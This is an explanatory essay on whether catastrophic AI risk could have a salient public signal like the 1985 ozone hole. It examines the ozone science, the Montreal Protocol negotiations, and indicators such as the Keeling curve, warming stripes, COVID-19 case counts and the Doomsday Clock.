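# Can AI Risk Have a Signal Like the Ozone Hole?

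## What made the ozone hole a powerful signal?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Catastrophe could result from misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help make a weapon, or from systems acting on their own in ways nobody intended. These dangers are hard to convey to people outside the field because the worst outcomes have not happened and most of the evidence is in technical reports.

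In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring, and within a few years most people in rich countries had heard of the "ozone hole". Like AI risk, the danger was remote and technical, but the ozone hole became a salient signal, meaning an observable sign of a danger that many people notice, understand and take seriously. Catastrophic AI risk has no agreed equivalent. Whether it could have one depends partly on what made the ozone hole work as a signal, and on how much of its success came from features that other dangers lack.

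### The science in brief

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, above the weather, where it absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that can damage DNA and contribute to sunburn, cataracts and skin cancer. Without it "we would basically fry", the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon said in a talk described in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Antarctic about face*.

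In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and air-conditioners, would destroy part of the ozone layer. CFCs were useful because they are so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards for years until they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine, which attacks another ozone molecule. Because the chlorine isn't used up, a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. The work later won Molina and Rowland a share of a Nobel Prize, but for the first decade nobody clearly observed the gradual global thinning they had predicted.

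The ozone loss over Antarctica was much larger than anyone had forecast, and it appeared where few had thought to look. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone readings from Halley Bay, an Antarctic research station, in *Nature*. Average ozone in October, the southern spring, had plunged since the late 1970s, but the February average had not. The team plotted CFC concentrations on the same graph as the October readings. Blaming CFCs was reasonable but still a guess, as the historian Grevsmühl points out in *A visual history of the ozone hole* (2017). The 1974 chemistry could not by itself explain such a large loss over one continent in one season. The loss also depended on clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone once sunlight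 returns in spring. Researchers suggested a role for these clouds in 1986, and NASA's field expeditions later confirmed it.

### A number, a picture and a threat to the body

The phrase "ozone hole" runs together three things that reached the public separately: a measurement, an image and a reason for personal fear.

The measurements were unusually good. The British team had taken ozone readings in Antarctica almost without a break since 1957, using one type of instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, whose design had changed little since the 1920s. Nobody had to splice together records from different devices, a weakness that critics have exploited in other environmental graphs. Farman also plotted the data so that readers could see how abnormal the recent figures were without needing statistics. He drew the highest and lowest values recorded between 1957 and 1973 as an envelope, then plotted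 the October readings of the 1980s, which lay far below it. Some of the effect came from how the graph was drawn. Grevsmühl found an earlier draft by Shanklin with a longer time axis, on which the decline looks gentler than in the published version.

Farman thought anyone could see from these graphs what was happening. Other scientists responded quickly, but few news outlets took notice. Grevsmühl attributes this partly to the graph itself, which recorded events in the sky above one station that almost no reader could have found on a map.

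The image came from NASA later the same year. An instrument on its Nimbus 7 satellite took about 140,000 ozone measurements a day across the southern hemisphere. NASA's scientists joined points of equal value with contour lines and gave each band an arbitrary colour. In the earliest versions, the areas of worst depletion appeared in yellow and red against light blue. The news report that first brought the words "ozone hole" to a large public, in late 1985, used a simplified map with a black patch over Antarctica. NASA also ran the maps together as films, so that viewers could watch the hole open and close with the seasons. The images resembled the Apollo astronauts' photographs of the whole Earth, and they let people see the loss measured at one station as a change to the planet.

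The picture probably wasn't the only reason for the attention. NASA's maps also independently confirmed the British result, and the press might well have paid more attention to confirmation from a larger and far more famous agency in any form. Still, the contrast between the two releases is striking, since they described the same loss within the same year.

Medicine, rather than the graph or the map, gave people a reason to fear for their own health, because it had already linked ultraviolet light to skin cancer. The Irish Times' *Ozone layer success story can be used to combat climate change* gives this link much of the credit for the hole's success as a signal, because it turned a change in the upper atmosphere into "tangible effects on people's individual bodies". The radio programme Living on Earth's *Ozone Update* revisits a 1991 news item in which the US Environmental Protection Agency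 predicted that extra ultraviolet exposure would give 12 million Americans skin cancer over the following 50 years. Nearly everyone had felt sunburn, and anyone could reduce their exposure immediately by putting on a hat. Some people could also act on the cause. The United States had already banned CFCs as a propellant in most spray cans during the 1970s, but in Switzerland, where products containing CFCs had to carry a label, a television presenter told viewers in March 1987 that they could choose not to buy them.

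### Why people understood it

The best-known account of how the ozone hole won public attention comes from Sheldon Ungar, a sociologist at the University of Toronto. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he starts from the premise that as specialised knowledge grows, each person's share of it shrinks, and most people have neither the motive nor the training to follow most of science. Public ignorance of a scientific problem is therefore normal, and what needs explaining is why a few problems escape it. Ungar compared the ozone hole, which escaped public ignorance, with climate change, which in his view remained in "a public limbo".

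He gave two reasons. The ozone problem came with bridging metaphors, his term for images from popular culture that let lay people grasp a scientific problem. It also produced a hot crisis, a danger that people feel as immediate, concrete and relevant to everyday life.

Ungar had in mind the metaphor of a pierced shield. *Ozone Hole Again in the News, but Minus the Alarmism* (Bonta, 2023), an article in a conservative American magazine, quotes his examples at length in order to mock him. Audiences had spent years watching the shields of the Starship Enterprise fail under fire, and they had seen *Star Wars*, so they already knew what happens to people behind a broken shield when deadly rays arrive. They could fit the ozone layer, the hole and the ultraviolet light into that story without knowing any chemistry. The Science History Institute's *Whatever happened to the ozone hole* uses a more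 everyday comparison, the layer as the earth's sunscreen, which works in the same way.

Ungar contrasts the ozone hole with the greenhouse effect. A hole is plainly a fault, "something that a protective shield should not have". A greenhouse is a pleasant place where plants grow, and the greenhouse effect is a natural process that keeps the planet habitable. People have to learn that too much of it is dangerous, because the metaphor doesn't convey this. Climate change has had many other metaphors. A Vice article that draws on Ungar reproduces a list by the communications researcher Chris Russill that includes blankets, bathtubs, time bombs, angry beasts and sleeping drunks. None of them took hold as the hole did. This suggests that a metaphor for a danger has to make it look wrong at first sight, as well as be vivid.

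Ungar later added conditions that campaigners cannot control. In *Public scares* (Ungar, 2009), he argues that a new problem does better when it connects to worries that already dominate a society, as security issues did in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. He also acknowledges that luck in the timing of events can be critical.

The theory warrants caution because it explains two cases after the event, and those cases differ in much besides their metaphors. CFCs were a small family of products from a handful of manufacturers, whereas greenhouse gases come from most of what an industrial economy does, and people may find a danger easier to accept when the remedy requires little of them. A metaphor can also mislead. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes how many people came to believe that the hole lets in the heat that warms the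 planet. The public acquired a strong sense that something had broken and could hurt them, which is less than understanding but may be all that a signal needs to convey.

### Worry and salience

Polls on public concern can measure different things. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cited a poll in which 94 percent of Americans had heard that the ozone layer was thinning. That figure measures awareness, but not how much those people worried or whether they cared about ozone more than about jobs or crime.

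Issue salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. It differs from how worried people say they are when asked about the issue. A pollster who asks "How worried are you about AI?" has already raised the subject, and respondents can answer "very" without weighing AI against other problems. A pollster who asks "What is the most important problem facing the country?" will hear about AI only from respondents who think of it unprompted and rank it above everything else. Someone can therefore be sincerely frightened of AI and still vote based on food prices.

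The ozone hole was a famous and well-understood danger, but it was never most people's main concern. Between 1985 and 1987 it drew less attention than the Chernobyl accident, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle or ordinary city smog, and press coverage was fairly thin even in the United States. Historians disagree about whether it helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited ozone-destroying chemicals.

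### Six tests

The ozone hole suggests six questions to ask about any candidate for a salient signal. Is it measured? Is it visible? Does it threaten people personally? Can people attribute it to a cause? Does it accurately indicate the catastrophic danger? Does it come early enough to act on? The ozone hole does well on all six, but it is close to perfect only on measurement.

People needed maps to see the ozone hole, because ozone is an invisible gas. The "hole" is a region where the amount of ozone drops steeply for part of the year, though some always remains. Its sharp edge on the maps comes from the contour intervals and colours that NASA's scientists chose. The data were sound, and any map has to draw its lines somewhere, but the choice gave sceptics an easy complaint, which Bonta was still making in 2023.

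The ozone hole was less of a personal threat than people remember, because almost nobody lives under it. According to *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, peak losses in the 1990s reached 70 percent over Antarctica in spring, against 10 to 15 percent over New Zealand in summer and 3 percent for the globe over the whole year. In Punta Arenas, at the southern tip of Chile, Salon (2000) found a sunscreen brand teaching schoolchildren to protect themselves and a 15-year-old who said he could no longer ride his bike outside. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A "Hole" Lot of Alarmism Should Be a Lesson in Marrakech* quotes a 1995 study that put the town's extra ultraviolet exposure at about 1 percent a year, below the normal dose in many temperate places. The institute campaigns against environmental regulation, and an annual average can hide days of high exposure in spring, but NASA's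 Michael Kurylo made a similar point. "We're not talking about a single exposure to a death ray," he told Time's *Hats On!*, which added that about one American in six would develop skin cancer even with the ozone layer intact. The hazard was a somewhat higher chance of a disease people already knew, which was less dramatic than the shield metaphor suggested.

Strong evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole came only after its discovery. When the British team published in 1985, the case against CFCs in Antarctica rested on two lines that moved together on a graph, and NASA's maps showed neither the pollutants nor the countries that emitted them. Popular images made the connection visible. The German magazine Der Spiegel ran a cover with a black hole in a blue sky and a giant spray can beside it, and Schröder, in *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, calls this the moment when the German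 public grasped how serious the matter was. (He dates the cover to November 1987, after the treaty, while Grevsmühl puts it in August.) By then, expeditions to Antarctica were supplying evidence for the link that the cover presented as fact.

The ozone hole led people to the right conclusion about CFCs but exaggerated the scale of the wider danger. The same chlorine was thinning ozone everywhere, but the polar clouds that made the Antarctic loss so dramatic do not form over Paris or Chicago. Debora MacKenzie, a journalist at New Scientist, objected at the time to a documentary that opened with Antarctica, arguing that scientists understood the worldwide effect of CFCs far better than this one case, which might have had another cause. CFCs did turn out to be the cause, but her worry was reasonable in September 1987. If the expeditions had found a natural explanation, a public whose concern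 about CFCs rested entirely on the hole would have been in a weak position.

The hole was also found early enough to act on, even though the damage was already under way. Ozone losses kept growing through the 1990s, after the treaty, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. But the damage could heal, and once emissions fell, scientists could expect the hole to disappear by about 2050. Luck helped too, because one of the only two British stations measuring ozone in the region, Halley Bay, was almost at the centre of the hole.

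## Did the ozone hole bring about the Montreal Protocol?

The timing suggests that the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. The British team published its readings in May 1985, and governments signed the protocol 28 months later, on 16 September 1987. IISD, a Canadian environmental think tank, connects the two directly in its brief *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, which says that scientists found the hole, "the world was struck with fear", and leaders acted. In *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a teaching case for diplomats, Goodman and Bogart make the narrower claim that the discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its talks with industry and other governments.

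The chief US negotiator gives a different account, and scholars disagree about how much the hole mattered. The evidence best fits the view that the hole probably helped supporters of the first treaty, which was already in preparation, and did much more to bring about the later decision to eliminate CFCs.

### A treaty already in preparation

Some governments had been working on limits for a decade. The US Congress held hearings within months of Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper. In 1977 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. The American spray-can ban dates from the same period. Progress then slowed. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences published a lower estimate of the threat, and some members of Congress used it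 to argue against further regulation.

International diplomacy also started before the hole became news. In March 1985, two months before the British paper, twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework for cooperation and research. It "said very little about emissions", according to ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history. But the diplomats agreed to resume talks on a protocol with binding limits, and to aim to finish within two years. A group of countries including the United States, Canada and the Nordic states was already pressing for such limits.

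Formal negotiations opened in December 1986 and ended nine months later in Montreal. The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010) gives the initial target as a 50 percent reduction in CFCs by 1999. Governments did not agree to a complete phaseout until 1990, in London.

### The case against the hole

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, has made the best-known case against crediting the ozone hole with the treaty. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that during the talks the argument for controlling CFCs rested on "unproven scientific theories". Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Computer models predicted that existing emission levels would cause no global loss for at least another twenty years. The available measurements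 of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. The hole was the one dramatic observation, and most scientists treated it as an anomaly because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause.

Benedick therefore describes the treaty as preventive. Earlier environmental agreements had responded to harm that had already happened, but the governments at Montreal accepted immediate costs to avoid a harm that theory predicted.

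Leaving Antarctica out of their argument also made tactical sense for the Americans, because the hole might still turn out to be natural. MacKenzie had the same worry. Benedick insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, to avoid giving opponents "a gratuitous weapon".

He has an obvious reason to prefer this version, since it credits the treaty to the foresight of the diplomats who negotiated it. But the surviving records of the talks are consistent with his claim that the delegates did not formally consider the hole.

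There is also little sign of overwhelming public pressure. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Americans polled in December 1987 and January 1988 ranked ozone depletion fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half expressed "serious concern", although their government had already signed the treaty. The article also cites the small number of newspaper stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, but this is weaker evidence because the count stops just as the hole became news.

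### How the hole influenced the talks anyway

Although the hole had no formal place in the negotiations, the delegates knew about it. Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA who chaired the international ozone assessment, showed them pictures of it. One delegate later compared the effect to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. Watson thought the hole's size and its return every year made a particular impression on delegates from the European Community, the main opponent of controls.

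Benedick's own testimony is good evidence that public reaction mattered too. Late in the talks, opponents of the treaty inside the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position. They claimed, among other things, that people could solve the problem by wearing cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists, the press and the public ridiculed them, and Reagan personally reaffirmed his support for strong controls. The popular image of a hole in a shield may have made the hats easier to ridicule, though many people already knew that ozone loss was linked to skin cancer. Ridicule was only one influence on the decision. The declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) include handwritten guidance from Reagan and suggest that the Council of Economic Advisers influenced the cabinet more than earlier accounts recognized.

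*Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, by the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), offers one of several explanations for how uncertain science could produce a strong treaty. It credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials who pressed for regulation. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, Haas concluded that the network had its greatest effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because their decisions changed the situation for other governments and firms. This explanation does not require an alarmed public.

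Karen Litfin, another political scientist, tested that theory for her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994) and found that her evidence did not support it. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, sets out her reasoning in a review. Scientists did not fully agree, and what they knew could not by itself dictate a policy. Their forecasts also depended on how fast they assumed CFC use would grow. In one set of projections that Haas cites, emissions growing at 2.5 percent a year caused 90 percent more harm to health than emissions growing at 1.2 percent. Litfin concluded that science lent legitimacy to a policy only after someone had interpreted it and explained why it mattered for the decision.

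That conclusion suggests how the hole could influence delegates who had agreed not to discuss it. Before 1985, opponents of controls could treat doubts about the models as a reason to wait. Once it was clear that the models had missed an enormous loss of ozone, those doubts looked more like a reason for caution. Litfin called the resulting mood "a sense of crisis".

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann's *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) also gives the hole some credit. He argues that people had pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin, and that the hole made the problem seem urgent and drew policymakers' attention, especially because nobody had expected it. But he puts more weight on the economics of CFCs, and notes that the issue involved the public relatively little.

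### Substitutes and DuPont

Five companies in four countries dominated the production of CFCs, so negotiators had few producers to win over. The US spray-can ban had already led consumers to switch to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, which showed that people could do without at least some CFCs. Grundmann explains that American producers wanted rules that applied to everyone because their European competitors faced no equivalent ban.

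In September 1986, three months before formal talks began, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted international controls. DuPont supported a cap on the growth of emissions the same year. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that this broke the industry's united front, and that many observers suspected DuPont of wanting a treaty to create a market for its replacement chemicals. The company had identified a leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

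The substitutes were less advanced than Dialogue Earth implies when it concludes from this history that technology made the politics possible. DuPont had spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s, but it had to revive the programme in 1986, when regulation again looked likely. In 1988, the trade press still did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. Benedick argues that by setting targets beyond the best available technology, the treaty showed companies that research into alternatives would be profitable. Litfin called it a "chicken-and-egg situation", in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and many people thought regulation impossible without the promise of substitutes.

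It is hard to say how far the hole changed DuPont's mind. Falkner attributes the company's shift to growing scientific evidence against CFCs, and the hole was in the news in 1986. But European producers had access to the same evidence and kept resisting controls. The French firm Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks, and American negotiators once found an official European Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Even Britain, whose scientists had found the hole, opposed strict controls. Benedick alleges that the British government stopped funding the Antarctic team for political reasons, and that the American chemical industry's trade association paid instead. Commercial interest seems to explain who accepted controls in 1986 better than exposure to the evidence does, though the two could work together, since alarming evidence made regulation more likely and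 DuPont was well placed to profit from regulation.

Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects explanations based only on a company's pursuit of profit or only on agreement among experts. In his account, two rival networks fought over policy for years, and the supporters of regulation won by recruiting allies from the other side. DuPont is the clearest example. Some of the recruiting happened in private. The Foreign Service Journal describes a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, that Benedick used to help persuade sceptical industry representatives that the threat was real.

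The Option Space, a newsletter that draws lessons about AI from past crises, argues that the discovery led to the Protocol only because institutions, substitutes and political support were nearly all in place beforehand. The Vienna Convention supports the claim about institutions, but the claim is too strong for substitutes and political support, because the leading substitute was years from the market and opponents in Washington were still trying to weaken the American position in 1987.

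### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

The case that the ozone hole influenced policy is much stronger for the period after the protocol's signing. While diplomats negotiated in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere. About two weeks after the signing, they announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In October 1987 the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible.

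In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says that by then the evidence implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann says the panel agreed on the global decline but not on its causes. The evidence about the cause was stronger for Antarctica than for the rest of the world, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

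This order of events fits the account in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (Parson, 2003). Two alarming claims had emerged in 1985, one about Antarctica and the other about a large worldwide loss of ozone. Scientists reached an initial resolution of both only in the year after the Protocol, and their findings then led to wider calls to eliminate CFCs altogether.

The hole also showed why a 50 percent cut would not be enough. Benedick puts the natural level of chlorine over Antarctica at 0.6 parts per billion. As CFCs accumulated over decades, the level more than tripled without any visible effect on ozone. Once it passed about 2 parts per billion, springtime ozone collapsed. By 1988 the level had reached 3 parts per billion and was still rising. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent, so governments had to bring it back down to about 2. Halving CFC output could not do that, because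 the gases stay in the air for decades.

Governments responded quickly. According to press reports cited by Haas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency called for a total ban in September 1988, and the twelve members of the European Community agreed to one in March 1989. The London agreement followed in 1990. The Protocol required regular expert reviews, which allowed new findings to feed directly into the treaty, and the list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

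Companies still influenced the details. Falkner shows that ICI, a British producer, moved quickly towards HFCs, which contain no chlorine, while DuPont and others also expanded production of HCFCs, which do some damage to ozone. In the early 1990s, most European governments pushed for an early end to some of these transitional chemicals while the United States was more reluctant, nearly reversing their earlier roles.

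### A late warning

Because of the threshold, the hole was a poor early warning. Someone who watched only the ozone readings would have seen nothing wrong while chlorine more than tripled. Measurements of CFCs in the air could have given an earlier warning, but only to someone who knew that CFCs could destroy ozone. The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the atmosphere in the early 1970s and, as Haas notes, assumed that they were harmless. Molina and Rowland's theory explained why his measurements mattered.

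Benedick adds a story that is now a popular example of experts blinded by their assumptions. He says American and Japanese satellites had missed the hole because their computers automatically rejected any reading far below what the models allowed. This is misleading about the American data, because NASA's software marked very low values as suspect but did not erase them. By late 1984 the agency's scientists had made experimental maps of declining ozone in the southern hemisphere, and NASA could confirm the British result so quickly because it still had the readings. Benedick also says the British measurements came from balloons, but the team's instruments were on the ground. Disbelief probably caused more of the delay than software did. According to Benedick, the British scientists hesitated to publish because the losses seemed too fantastic.

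## How have other global risks been given a public indicator?

Scientists could track the ozone problem through its cause, the chlorine in the air, or through the damage, the loss of ozone. Indicators for other global risks can likewise track a cause, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, or a harm, such as the number of deaths. Where there is nothing suitable to count, or too much, a panel can publish its judgement of how dangerous the situation is. Indicators of cause usually change first, but people need a theory to connect them with the harm they fear. People can understand an indicator of harm without a theory, but it changes only after some have already suffered. A panel's judgement can cover catastrophes that have never happened, provided that the public trusts the panel.

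Four well-known indicators cover this range.

| Indicator | What it tracks | How its producers make it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeling curve | A cause: carbon dioxide in the air | Two research institutions take continuous readings in Hawaii | Scientists and officials, and the public when the series sets a record |
| Warming stripes | An effect: average global temperature | A climate scientist turns each year's average into a coloured bar | The general public, on posters, clothing and social media |
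| COVID-19 case counts | An early sign of harm: infections that a test has confirmed | Health authorities add up positive tests | Most people in many countries, daily, at the height of the pandemic |
| Doomsday Clock | A judgement: how close humanity is to global catastrophe | A board of experts chooses a time once a year | News audiences around the world, once a year |

### A precise record of a cause

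On 29 March 1958, Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California measured carbon dioxide at 313 parts per million (313 of every million molecules of dry air) at an observatory on Hawaii's Mauna Loa volcano. The graph of the readings since then is called the Keeling curve. According to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026), the monthly average reached 432.0 parts per million in May 2026, 38 percent above Keeling's first measurement.

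The site suits the purpose because the air that reaches it has mixed over thousands of miles of ocean and carries little local pollution. *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explains that the agency keeps only measurements from hours when its instruments are sampling this "background" air. NOAA then averages the hours into days and the days into months.

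The line rises and falls each year as it climbs. Plants in the northern hemisphere absorb carbon dioxide as they grow and release it as they decay, so the readings peak in May, fall through the summer and rise again in autumn. Keeling was the first to recognise both this cycle and the rise from one year to the next. To show the trend without the seasons, NOAA works out the usual seasonal swing from seven neighbouring years and removes it.

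The series is also unusually easy to trust. NOAA started its own measurements in 1974, independently of Scripps, and in May 2026 the two results differed by 0.3 parts per million. When Mauna Loa erupted in November 2022 and lava buried the access road, both teams measured from a neighbouring volcano until NOAA staff flew in by helicopter and installed solar panels and batteries to restart the instruments. The next interruption may have a political cause, as R&D World reported in May 2026 that a proposed NOAA budget for 2027 would cut the observatory's funding.

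The rise has accelerated over almost seven decades of these measurements. Carbon dioxide increased by an average of 0.8 parts per million a year in the 1960s and 2.6 over the past decade, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm* (2026). Betts, Jones and colleagues expected the level at Mauna Loa to rise by about 2.4 parts per million in 2026, too fast for the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C (*Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*).

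The curve may still have had an effect. Emissions might have grown faster without it, and governments could hardly have negotiated about greenhouse gases without knowing that the gases were accumulating. But the evidence on either side is indirect, because nobody can observe the same decades without the curve.

The carbon dioxide record has weaknesses as a public signal. The gas is invisible and harmless to breathe at these levels, so the measured level frightens only people who already accept the theory connecting it to heat and floods. UC San Diego's announcement explains that theory by comparing the gas to a blanket, which is not an alarming image. The news also barely changes from year to year. A climate scientist told Scientific American (2026) that many of his colleagues saw the latest high as "here it is again, another record in the wrong direction".

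### A picture of the trend

Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, published the warming stripes in May 2018 to make the rise in global temperature easy to grasp. Each stripe shows the average global temperature for one year, starting in 1850. Blue stripes are cooler than a reference period, red stripes are warmer, and deeper colours mark larger differences. Global temperature is a step between the cause of climate change and its harms. Carbon dioxide raises it, and most people are hurt by the consequences, such as heatwaves and crop failures.

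The usual version of the warming stripes has no dates, numbers or axes, because Hawkins wanted people with little scientific knowledge to understand it and start talking about the climate. It has spread more widely than most scientific graphs, appearing on kitchenware, sports kit, music festival stages and the cover of a book by Greta Thunberg. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, included a more complex stripe graph in its 2023 report.

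For years nobody seems to have tested how the stripes affected the people who saw them. Dawson, Zhang and colleagues believe the two experiments in *Know Your Stripes?* were the first to do so. In August 2024 they recruited 315 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into three groups. One group saw the normal red and blue stripes for at least 20 seconds, another saw the same data in yellow and purple, and the third saw no graph. All three then answered questions about temperature, risk, emotion and what they were willing to do.

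The stripes made no detectable difference to how dangerous people thought climate change was, how they felt about it, or how much public money they would spend on it. When asked to divide government money between health, climate and policing, people who had seen the red and blue stripes gave climate 27 percent, and people who had seen no stripes gave it 28 percent. On average, participants thought the world had warmed by 6.8°C since 1850, when the true figure is a little over 1°C. Among people new to the stripes, those who saw them gave higher, and therefore less accurate, estimates than those who did not. People trusted the red and blue version more than a yellow and purple one, although both showed identical data.

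Surprisingly, people who saw stripes were slightly less willing to change their behaviour or vote for climate policies, scoring 5.7 out of 10 against 6.2 among those who saw no graph. The researchers suggest that the picture might make people feel helpless, or that so much red might act as a stop sign. But the result came from an exploratory analysis, and the ordinary comparison of the three groups found no significant difference, so it is too early to explain it and safer to conclude that brief exposure did little.

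In October 2024 the team showed another 315 people three versions of the red and blue graph. More than half of those who saw dates, temperatures and bars of different heights gave a roughly correct figure for past warming, compared with a quarter of those who saw the plain stripes. Perceived risk again stayed the same. People who overestimated past warming were somewhat more willing to act, so communicators who correct the error might weaken that motivation.

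These experiments are a limited test of the stripes. The participants were already worried, averaging 7.4 out of 10 for perceived risk in the first study, so a graph had limited room to raise that score. Hawkins also designed the stripes to start conversations, which the experiments didn't test because participants answered an online questionnaire alone. The results still challenge the assumption that a popular picture must be changing minds.

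Climate data has had a larger effect on people when presented as yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than as gradual measurements, such as average temperature. NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Perceived impact of climate change by NOMIS researchers* (2025) summarises experiments with 799 people that compared the two. The British Psychological Society describes one in which some participants saw a town's history as a smooth temperature line and others saw a bar for each year, marked as freeze or no freeze. Those who saw the bars rated the impact of climate change about 12 percent higher. Across the experiments, the gap between the groups was 0.4 standard deviations, usually regarded as a small to medium effect.

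The researchers think people dismiss small movements in a line as ordinary variation but see a run of winters without ice as a sudden break, even when the underlying change is gradual. This may help explain the difference between the ozone hole and the Keeling curve, since NASA's maps gave the ozone loss a similarly sharp edge. However, the advantage comes partly from an illusion, and the experiments measured how serious people thought the change was, not whether they acted on it.

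### Counting infections

The daily COVID-19 count reached people much faster than any climate series could. Johns Hopkins University launched an online map of confirmed cases on 22 January 2020, when nearly all of them were in China. By spring, governments in many countries were announcing new totals every day.

Those totals were smaller than the number of infections and did not always rise and fall with it. A confirmed case is a person whose positive test has reached the health authorities, so the count depended on how many people took tests and who they were. Suppose 20,000 people in a city are infected in one week. Tests are scarce, so doctors test only 2,000 people, all with symptoms. A quarter are positive, and the city reports 500 cases. Two weeks later only 16,000 people are infected, but the city tests 6,000 people, including some without symptoms. Fifteen percent are positive, and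 it reports 900 cases. The published count has risen by 80 percent while the number of infected people has fallen by a fifth.

In this example, the share of positive tests fell from 25 to 15 percent, which would have hinted to a careful reader that the count was misleading. But that share also falls when more healthy people get tested, so it is not conclusive on its own. The count could also understate infections, because many never entered the official figures once people were testing themselves at home. Deaths depended less on testing and came closer to measuring harm, but they followed infections by weeks. Even an accurate count was hard to interpret during rapid growth, since many people underestimate how fast a doubling quantity increases.

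Despite these faults, the figures accompanied an abrupt change in behaviour. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses to separate the effect of government orders from people's own choices. They compared neighbouring areas under different rules. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points in spring 2020, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of them. Traffic began to drop before the orders took effect, and it responded strongly to the number of COVID-19 deaths reported in the county.

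That is good evidence that people acted on local information about harm without waiting for instructions. It's weaker evidence that they were responding to the published number, because a county that reports more deaths also has more frightening news and more residents who know somebody in hospital. The finding is also about deaths, which may have frightened people more than cases did.

The response then faded. American authorities reported roughly 30,000 new cases a day at the first peak in April 2020 and about 800,000 a day in January 2022, yet people went out much more during the later wave. They were tired of restrictions, but ignoring the higher count was also partly reasonable. Wider testing was finding a larger share of infections, and vaccines and earlier infections had made each one much less likely to kill. Johns Hopkins stopped updating its map in March 2023, and the pandemic produced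 little lasting investment in preventing the next one.

### Publishing a judgement

The Doomsday Clock uses closeness to midnight to represent the risk of global catastrophe, and it does not depend on any single measurement. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago, introduced the clock in 1947. A board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies sets the time each year after consulting a group that includes eight Nobel laureates.

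The Doomsday Clock first stood at seven minutes to midnight, according to AFP's *‘Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight, a year into Trump term* (2026). It moved back to 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War. On 27 January 2026 the board set it at 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the reasons, including the approaching end of the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, record levels of carbon dioxide, and the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria that could escape natural controls. It also discusses AI as a possible aid in designing new pathogens, a component of military systems and a source of disinformation.

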